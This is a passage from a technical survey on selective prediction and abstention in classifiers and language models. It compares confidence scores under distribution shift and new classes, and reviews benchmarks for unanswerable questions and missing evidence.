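| Nearest neighbours | 0.99 | 1.18 | 10.8 | 1.24 | 7.16 |

On the mixture of ordinary photographs and new classes, the risk for most scores rose again as coverage approached zero, almost to the error rate without abstention, so a user who raised the threshold to be safer would have got worse answers. The two margin scores and the nearest-neighbour score avoided this. But the nearest-neighbour result somewhat overstates how well the method performs, because Liang and colleagues used the number of neighbours that worked best and found the method very sensitive to that choice.

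The logit gap was only slightly better than softmax over all coverage levels on this mixture, at 11.7 against 12.6. Its advantage is mainly in the most confident answers, which matter most to a user who needs a very low error rate.

New classes can't be the whole explanation for softmax's poor result, because its most confident answers were already unreliable on ordinary photographs. Cattelan and Silva found the same fault in many of the 84 ImageNet classifiers they tested. One of them, EfficientNet-V2-XL, never got below a 5% error rate at any coverage. Their remedy subtracts the average logit $\mu$, divides by the size of the resulting vector, and uses the largest value as the score:

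$$s(x)=\frac{z_{(1)}-\mu}{\lVert z-\mu\rVert_p}.$$

The user picks the exponent $p$ with held-out labelled data, and one example per class can be enough. With a retuned score, EfficientNet-V2-XL reached a 2% error rate at 55.3% coverage. After tuning, a classifier's accuracy almost entirely determined how well it performed with abstention. Scores that helped on ordinary data also helped under distribution shift. Much of the apparent failure under shift may therefore come from a poor softmax score that the user could have fixed beforehand.

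Liang and colleagues also found that the margin scores worked best on other pretrained ImageNet classifiers, and that the logit gap beat softmax on CIFAR-10. Outside ImageNet and CIFAR-10, the logit gap had no clear advantage. On wildlife pictures from familiar and new camera locations, its AURC was 10.0 and softmax's was 10.1, but softmax did better over the lowest 10% of coverage (1.38 against 1.84). On Amazon reviews from familiar and new users, softmax had a slightly lower overall AURC (14.0 against 14.2).

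The test with all three sets also provides little evidence about new classes. Judging by the sizes of the sets, new classes made up only 1.7% of the inputs in that test, compared with 26% in the two-part mixture. The good results in the three-part test mostly reflect performance on corrupted photographs.

### Ranking by right and wrong answers

Heng and Soh start from a different question: among the inputs that arrive in deployment, how do those the classifier gets right differ from those it gets wrong? Let $p_{\text{correct}}(x)$ be the density of the first group and $p_{\text{wrong}}(x)$ that of the second. The best score is the ratio

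$$\frac{p_{\text{correct}}(x)}{p_{\text{wrong}}(x)}$$

or anything that ranks inputs in the same order. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result in statistics. Among all selectors that refuse a given share of the right answers, one that puts a threshold on this ratio accepts the fewest wrong ones.

The ratio is closely related to Chow's rule. If the classifier's accuracy in deployment is $a$, the chance that its answer to $x$ is right is

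$$\frac{a\,p_{\text{correct}}(x)}{a\,p_{\text{correct}}(x)+(1-a)\,p_{\text{wrong}}(x)},$$

which rises with the ratio. Suppose the animal classifier is right on 90% of its inputs, and blurred shapes make up 2% of the pictures it gets right and 20% of those it gets wrong. The ratio for a blurred shape is 0.1, and the chance of a right answer is $0.018/(0.018+0.020)$, or 47%.

A zebra counts towards $p_{\text{wrong}}$ because any label the classifier gives it is wrong. A charcoal horse counts towards $p_{\text{correct}}$ if the classifier labels it correctly and towards $p_{\text{wrong}}$ if not. The ratio therefore doesn't have to distinguish between kinds of shift. The optimal SCOD rule requires a separate density for new classes because it lets the user weight new-class inputs separately, whereas selective risk counts all mistakes equally.

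Bai and Jin prove a similar result for answers that differ in value. To maximize total reward within a limit on the expected loss, a selector should rank inputs by expected loss divided by expected reward, from lowest to highest. An answer with an expected loss of 0.03 and a reward of 2 comes before one with a loss of 0.02 and a reward of 1.

### Estimating the ratio from distances

Nobody knows the two densities, so Heng and Soh estimate them from labelled training examples. They run the classifier on these examples and store the network's internal features in two groups, one for right answers and one for wrong answers. For a new input, let $u_i$ be the distance to its $i$-th nearest neighbour in the first group and $v_i$ the distance to its $i$-th nearest neighbour in the second. The first score, $\Delta$-KNN, is

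$$s_{\Delta\text{-KNN}}(x)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log v_i-\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log u_i.$$

The score is high when the input is closer to examples the classifier got right than to examples it got wrong. It uses log distances because closer neighbours indicate higher density. In a space with $D$ features, the estimated density is inversely proportional to the neighbour distance raised to the power $D$, so the log of the density ratio is $D$ times a difference of log distances, plus a constant.

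The second score, $\Delta$-MDS, summarizes each group by its class averages and a shared measure of how the features vary. It is the squared distance to the nearest average in the "wrong" group minus the squared distance to the nearest average in the "right" group, both scaled by that variation. The score is optimal if the features of right and wrong answers follow Gaussian distributions.

Either score can be added to the logit gap, with a constant that keeps one from overwhelming the other. Heng and Soh call such combinations optimal too, under an extra assumption about how the densities combine. But two scores that were both optimal for the same deployment inputs would rank those inputs identically, so adding them would gain nothing. If combining them improves the results, that is evidence that neither was optimal alone.

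### Results on images and reviews

Heng and Soh mixed ordinary ImageNet photographs with one changed set at a time, such as sketches, renditions or heavily corrupted copies. For a version of CLIP, the average AURC over seven test sets, including ordinary ImageNet alone, was 8.43 for softmax, 5.67 for the logit gap, 5.01 for the gap combined with $\Delta$-KNN, 14.8 for SIRC and 21.5 for energy. Energy's NAURC was 1.15, which is worse than choosing at random.

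Comparing right with wrong examples reduced the AURC from 9.83 for an ordinary nearest-neighbour score to 5.89 for $\Delta$-KNN. With roughly one labelled example per class, the combination had an AURC of 4.81 on ordinary photographs, about the same as the gap alone (4.83). With all the labelled data, its AURC fell to 3.98.

EVA and ResNet-50 have fixed outputs for all thousand ImageNet classes, so Heng and Soh tested them only on the four sets that cover every class. The table compares all three networks on those four:

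| Score | CLIP | EVA | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax output | 11.5 | 5.43 | 16.5 |
| Logit gap | 7.39 | 4.11 | 16.2 |
| SIRC | 19.1 | 5.87 | 31.3 |
| $\Delta$-KNN | 7.32 | 4.31 | 25.3 |
| $\Delta$-KNN with logit gap | 6.43 | 4.00 | 16.0 |
| $\Delta$-MDS with logit gap | 6.51 | 3.86 | 15.8 |

In their text, Heng and Soh compare EVA's 3.86 with CLIP's 5.01, but CLIP's figure includes three test sets that EVA wasn't tested on. On the four sets used for both models, CLIP's best result is 6.43, so EVA's lead is more than twice as large as their comparison suggests. Part of that lead comes from EVA's higher accuracy, since it labelled 84.3% of ordinary photographs correctly and CLIP labelled 80.4%.

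The gains nearly disappear with ResNet-50. The best combination improved on softmax by only 0.7 points, and on the set with sketches, softmax was better than every other score. $\Delta$-KNN alone was much worse than softmax, which suggests that distances between this network's features don't predict its mistakes well.

On Amazon reviews, the differences were smaller still. On the shifted test set, the AURC was 13.9 for softmax, 14.1 for the logit gap, and 13.6 for the best combination, $\Delta$-MDS with softmax.

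An appendix reports separate tests with new classes, including plants and scenes. With CLIP, the average AURC was 11.6 for softmax, 9.73 for the gap and 8.31 for the gap with $\Delta$-KNN. With EVA, it was 8.20 for softmax and 6.80 for the gap, while $\Delta$-MDS alone did best with 5.70. These alternatives to softmax therefore helped with new classes, even though they used no new-class examples. One of the four test sets came from Places, whose images can show known ImageNet classes, so some predictions counted as errors may have been correct. None of the tests combined new classes with changed pictures of known ones.

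### What the optimality claim assumes

The lemma concerns the densities of right and wrong answers in deployment, but the difference scores estimate them from training examples. Under a shift, the training and deployment densities can be very different, and more training data only brings the estimate closer to the training densities.

Suppose the classifier with a label for violins but none for violas gets 900 of 1,000 training pictures right. Among the violin-shaped ones, it gets 90 right and one wrong. The ratio there is

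$$\frac{90/900}{1/100}=10.$$

Now let deployment add 90 violas that look the same, all of which the classifier calls violins. There are then 91 wrong answers among the violin-shaped pictures and 190 in total, and the ratio falls to

$$\frac{90/900}{91/190}\approx0.21.$$

The classifier's chance of being right on these pictures drops from 99% to 50%. A score based on the training examples still uses a ratio of 10, because the violas lie close to pictures that the classifier got right.

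Charcoal drawings may instead lie far from both groups of training examples, so the difference between the two distances may not indicate whether the classifier labels them correctly. The good results with new classes show that the training ratio was a useful guide on those test sets, but it may not be on others.

Softmax is optimal when its largest output equals the chance of a right answer, and new classes also break this condition. That chance is zero for an input from a new class, but with $K$ labels the largest output is always at least $1/K$. Heng and Soh's proof for the logit gap also requires nearly all the probability to fall on the top two labels. The second picture in the four-label example violates this because the three labels other than the top one are equally likely.

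### Later comparisons

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction*, also found that softmax often beat new-class detectors at catching CLIP's mistakes. CLIP normally compares a picture with the text of each label. Their method also compares the picture with the average features of 16 labelled photographs of the predicted class. If CLIP calls a dog a seaplane, the picture should look unlike the seaplane photographs. Across 17 datasets, the method improved AURC by up to 51.87% over existing scores. The datasets included sketches and renditions, but the tests focused on mistakes among known classes.

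Not every distance helps, however. Gogulapati combined softmax and entropy with the distance to the average of the predicted class, for one small network on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Adding the distance lowered the AUROC for detecting errors from 0.924 to 0.881. At the certified 5% target described earlier, the network answered 80.6% of test images with the three-part score, about four percentage points fewer than with entropy alone. Unlike the scores of Heng and Soh, this distance used only correctly classified examples.

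In their study of selectors with two thresholds, Li and colleagues compared softmax with 18 alternatives on mixtures of known and new ImageNet classes. Used alone, none had a lower AURC than softmax when the new classes were similar to the known ones, and only one did when they were very different. On CIFAR-100, all four versions of SIRC beat softmax on both kinds of mixture, so SIRC's poor results with CLIP don't hold for every network. The comparison leaves out the logit gap.

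Adding a distance score with its own threshold lowered softmax's AURC on ImageNet from 24.1 to 22.6 for new classes similar to the known ones and from 9.8 to 7.7 for very different ones. These figures are optimistic because Li and colleagues used the test data to choose the best pair of thresholds at each coverage level. They also measured coverage only on known-class inputs, so their AURC values aren't comparable with those of Liang and colleagues.

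Stronger covariate shifts worsen the confidence ranking as well as accuracy. Rabanser and Papernot found that the gap to a perfect ordering widened as image corruption became more severe. No score seems to avoid this everywhere. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* cites a benchmark of medical images under shift in which no single score was best across settings.

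### Choosing a threshold

Neither Liang and colleagues nor Heng and Soh certify a threshold, so neither group guarantees an error rate. Liang and colleagues leave the choice of threshold to future work. Both groups compute their curves from labelled test data that already contain the shifts, and users usually don't have such data before deployment.

Li and colleagues tested how well thresholds chosen with one set of new classes work on another. They chose the thresholds on a mixture of CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 images, with CIFAR-10 as the new classes, and then replaced the CIFAR-10 images with handwritten digits. They measured F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of answers that are right) and recall (the share of known-class inputs that the selector accepts and the classifier labels correctly). With the old thresholds, the two-score selector had an F1 of 26.0% on the new mixture.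 The best thresholds for the digits would have given 31.9%, but finding them required labels from that mixture.

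## Does the distinction survive when the label set can be changed at run time?

A zebra is a new-class input for the animal classifier because the ten labels chosen before training don't include it. Many newer models let users enter the possible labels with each picture, so they can add "zebra" without retraining. The distinction survives, but whether an input is new-class now depends on the user's list. Models that write free-text answers can name almost any class, but some questions have no correct answer, and for others the input doesn't contain the evidence for the correct answer.

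### A list of words as the label space

CLIP, which several earlier experiments used, is a vision-language model: it converts both pictures and text into vectors. It compares the picture's vector $e$ with a vector $t_j$ for each label $j$ on the user's list and predicts the most similar label:

$$f(x)=\arg\max_{j\in\mathcal{Y}}\cos(e,t_j).$$

Suppose a picture of a zebra has a similarity of 0.24 with "horse", 0.20 with "deer" and much less with the other eight animals. CLIP multiplies similarities by about 100 before the softmax, so "horse" gets a probability of about 98%. If the user adds "zebra" to the labels and its similarity is 0.30, "zebra" gets 99.7% and "horse" only 0.2%. Adding the label has turned a new-class input into an ordinary one, although the picture and the network are unchanged.

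Heng and Soh argue that most practical shifts are covariate shifts for such models, because the label set is large and users can fit it to the task. An unfamiliar picture will usually still have its correct label on the list, so they tested their scores mainly on changed pictures of known classes. The argument is plausible if the user knows roughly what kinds of pictures to expect, but they don't measure how often real lists lack the correct label.

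### What a finite list leaves out

Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, tested what happens when the correct label is missing from the list. They gave six vision-language classifiers, including CLIP, the same 50,000 ImageNet pictures twice, first with all thousand labels and then with each picture's own label removed, so they counted every answer in the second run as wrong.

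They then looked for a confidence threshold that would separate the correct answers in the first test from the errors in the second. At thresholds that kept 95% of the correct answers, only 46% to 58% of the accepted answers were correct, depending on the model. For 95% of accepted answers to be correct, the threshold had to reject nearly 89% or more of each model's correct answers.

These figures depend on the share of pictures with no valid label. That share was half, and the calculation left out ordinary misclassifications. CLIP's result implies that it accepted about 69% of the pictures whose label was missing. If only 5% of deployment pictures lacked a label, the same calculation would give 94% correct answers instead of 46%. Some answers counted as errors may also have been right. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) shows an ImageNet picture labelled "espresso"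 whose corrected labels include "coffee mug", so removing "espresso" would leave a valid answer.

Adding every word in the dictionary to the label set is a poor solution. If a picture's true label is already in the set, a new word can replace a correct prediction but can't fix a wrong one, because the true label still scores lower than the old prediction. Accuracy on the old classes can therefore only fall or stay the same, and all new correct answers come from pictures of the added classes.

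Suppose adding the label "zebra" produces the right answer for 90% of zebras but turns a right answer into a wrong one for 1% of the other pictures. The number of right answers rises only if zebras make up more than about 1.1% of the inputs. Most words in a dictionary describe things that a given camera will almost never capture. When Miller and colleagues added categories related to the ImageNet classes to the list, accuracy fell and missing labels became harder to detect.

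The words in the list matter, as well as how many there are. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* reports that performance on multiple-choice questions was 10–15% lower with wrong options that were hard to tell from the right one than with randomly chosen ones.

A user who doesn't know which word is missing could add words that serve only to trigger a refusal. The phrase "none of the above" isn't enough for CLIP, because the model computes the phrase's vector independently of the other labels. Miller and colleagues instead added 2,500 random strings, such as "braxl", and refused any picture that matched one of them best. For ImageBind, another of the six models, this reduced the number of answers to pictures with a missing label from 50,000 to 22,872, but accuracy on listed classes fell from 76.8% to 68.4%. With some models, the pictures refused because of the strings were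 mostly ones that already had low confidence.

*QueryAdapter* (2025) takes its extra words from the deployment environment. It generates captions for objects the system has already observed and uses the most common class names as labels to reject. This can supply words for common objects, but not for a zebra the first time one appears.

### Tests with the right answer removed

Models that combine a language model with image input can read all the options together, so "none of the above" can have its usual meaning. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) tested this on pictures of birds and dogs. It removed the correct answer and made "None of the above" the only valid choice among four. When the options did not include class names, the models chose it this often:

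| Model | Birds | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 3.2% | 3.8% |
| InternVL 2.5-8B | 17.7% | 33.5% |

Random guessing would score 25%, so Qwen chose the option less often than chance. Both are small, older models, and the results may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026.

A model could do well on such a test by always choosing "none of the above". According to *Dr. No* (2026), the MM-UPD benchmark guards against this by pairing each unsolvable question with a solvable one and giving credit only if the model answers the solvable one and abstains on the other. It has separate tests for a missing correct option, options that don't fit the question, and a question that doesn't fit the picture. Adding an option to the list can fix a missing correct option, but not a question that doesn't fit the picture.

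### Questions with no correct answer

A model that writes its own answers can identify a zebra without being given a list of labels. But if a horse has no hat, the model can correctly answer "What colour is the horse's hat?" only if it is allowed to reject the question's premise. *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) distinguishes such false premises from unanswerable questions, which have no documented consensus answer even with more context, and from questions that omit a necessary detail.

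If "this can't be answered" counts as an answer, all these questions have a correct label again. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) does this for scientific claims, with the labels "supports", "refutes" and "not enough information". Abstention is a separate step that can apply to any of the three. But the paper's confidence score measures how strongly the evidence supports or refutes a claim. If a claim rests on a single condition and there is little evidence either way, "not enough information" is the right label but has low confidence, so a strict threshold would reject many of these correct answers.

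Benchmarks often don't separate impossible questions from hard ones. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) points out that AbstentionBench, a widely used collection, has only the categories "answerable" and "unanswerable". A very hard mathematics problem counts as answerable, even if a particular model can do no better than abstain.

*Beyond "I Don't Know"* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces UA-Bench, which separates the two. It contains over 3,500 questions from six datasets, and a model must answer each question, mark it as having no unique answer, or mark it as beyond the model's ability. The questions with no unique answer are fixed in advance, while a question counts as beyond a model's ability if it has an answer that the model fails to give. The table shows F1 scores in percent for identifying each of these two kinds. The score is high if the model identifies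 most questions of that kind and rarely mistakes the other kind for it.

| Model | Unanswerable, knowledge | Too hard, knowledge | Unanswerable, mathematics | Too hard, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.2 | 67.4 | 82.5 | 86.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.0 | 29.0 | 57.6 | 70.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 69.8 | 48.9 | 60.2 | 89.5 |
| Qwen3-235B, standard | 73.2 | 53.2 | 70.4 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 67.9 | 40.5 | 68.1 | 0.0 |

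Ren and colleagues conclude that models are generally worse at identifying questions beyond their ability than at identifying unanswerable ones. In this table, that is true for knowledge questions, but for mathematics it is true only of the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B, which never correctly classified a problem as beyond its ability. Ren and colleagues suggest that training for reasoning may bias a model towards finding a solution, so that it attributes its failures to the question. When asked which joke someone removed from Wikipedia's "Dragon" page on a leap day before 2008, models often classified the question as vague, although it has a definite answer.

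Selective risk doesn't depend on why a model refuses to answer, but the reason matters for what happens next. A vague question calls for clarification from the user, and a hard one calls for a search tool or a stronger model.

### One confidence score for wrong and unanswerable

In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) tested whether ordinary confidence detects both wrong answers and unanswerable questions in five language models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. A score trained on the probabilities of the models' answers separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.84, but separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.67. A classifier trained on the models' internal states reached 0.97 to 0.99 on the second task.

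That near-perfect result overstates what can be read from the internal states, because the two groups of questions came from different sources and a classifier given only the words in the question reached 0.87. Wagner therefore also used real questions from Reddit, some of which rest on a false premise. On these questions, the internal states gave 0.69 to 0.73, the words alone 0.59, and answer confidence 0.50 to 0.58, which is close to chance.

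When told to check premises, Llama-3.1-8B challenged 74% of the false premises but also 57% of the sound questions. When the internal-state classifier selected which questions got that instruction, the model challenged 42% of the false premises and 14% of the sound questions.

Wagner then used one threshold for answerability and another for confidence, and certified two limits with binomial bounds. The model may answer at most 15% of unanswerable questions, and it may give at most 50% of its wrong answers to answerable questions. With Llama-3.1-8B, this policy kept 75% of the correct answers, while a confidence threshold alone kept 31%. But the test set contained only 16 correct answers, so the policy kept 12 and the confidence threshold kept 5.

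The limits are also loose. In the experiment, half the questions were unanswerable, and the model answered 42% of the others correctly. With that mix, the limits would allow about 58% of the answers given to be wrong.

### Answers that the evidence doesn't support

The correct label for a blurred video of a horse is still "horse", but the blur may hide everything that distinguishes the horse from a deer. Adding labels doesn't help here, and neither does asking whether the question makes sense.

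*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste, 2026) presents a benchmark of 2,079 questions about pictures and documents. About half are unanswerable, mostly because the researchers hid or corrupted the evidence, added contradictions or changed the question. On the part based on university-level science questions, GPT-5 answered 68.3% of the answerable questions correctly but abstained on only 4.9% of the unanswerable ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 60.7% and 1.2%.

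A prompt that stated consequences for wrong answers raised abstention on unanswerable questions to 37.2% for GPT-5 and 41.7% for Claude. Adding a second agent to check the first agent's answer raised Claude's abstention rate to 82.9% under the standard prompt, but lowered its accuracy on answerable questions to 38.2%. The models abstained more readily when evidence was absent than when it was degraded or contradictory. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) found that offering "Unknown" as an answer to questions about degraded pictures did not by itself stop models from answering without visual evidence.

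In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, Ortiz (2026) removed evidence without changing the questions. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, answered 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos, first from 15 to 18 frames and then from six, and stated its confidence between 0 and 1.

| | 15–18 frames | 6 frames |
|---|---|---|
| Median confidence | 0.90 | 0.90 |
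| Mean confidence | 0.832 | 0.804 |
| Error rate without a threshold | 23.6% | 27.4% |
| Coverage at a threshold of 0.71 | 63.7% | 53.7% |
| Selective risk at a threshold of 0.71 | 9.4% | 9.3% |

A selective predictor needs confidence to follow the chance of a right answer, not the number of frames. With two thirds of the frames gone, that chance fell by about four percentage points and mean confidence by about three. At the old threshold, the predictor kept its error rate by refusing more questions. The small drop in confidence therefore doesn't establish Ortiz's conclusion that the model can't detect when it lacks evidence.

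On questions about what is visible in the video, such as who or where, coverage at the same threshold stayed at 81%, but errors rose from 6 to 11 out of 81 answers. The averages do not show this increase because errors fell on questions about the order of events. In a separate test, Ortiz showed the model only the first half of each video and read its confidence from the probabilities of the answer letters. Accuracy fell from 82.4% to 77.3%, but the mean probability of the chosen answer fell only from 0.871 to 0.861. These samples are small, but they suggest that confidence can fail to reflect some losses of evidence.

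### Which guarantees carry over

Changing the label list creates a new classifier. If a user certifies a 2% error rate with ten animal labels and then adds "zebra", both the answers and the softmax scores change, so the certificate no longer applies. The user can run the same labelled pictures through the model with the new list and certify a new threshold, provided the errors on those pictures didn't influence the choice of labels. Unless the user adds labelled pictures of zebras, the new certificate covers only the original ten animals.

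PQ learning's assumption about labels fails when the label set has no correct word for an input. Adding a label such as "none of these" or "unanswerable" can restore the assumption, under the same conditions as adding "unknown" in the example with two worlds. One condition is that the rule for assigning the label belongs to a limited class, and nobody has shown that this holds for false premises in ordinary language.

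Binomial and conformal certificates don't need such a rule, but they do need labelled examples that include missing words or unanswerable questions and come from the same distribution as in deployment. Each of Wagner's separate limits is a rate within one group of questions, so they have the advantage of remaining valid if unanswerable questions become more common, as long as the questions within each group stay similar.

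Missing evidence leaves the correct label in $\mathcal{Y}$ but can make it impossible to infer. If two videos with different answers share the same six frames, no rule based only on those frames can be right about both. The noise-free PQ theorem then no longer applies, and only the much weaker guarantee for imperfect rules remains. Chow's rule still applies because it depends only on the probability of each answer given the remaining frames.

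Reweighting can also work if the labelled sample already contains six-frame videos and frames go missing for reasons unrelated to the answer. If a camera drops frames mainly when an animal runs, the same six frames can have different answer probabilities in deployment than in the labelled sample, and reweighting then fails, as it did for the violas.
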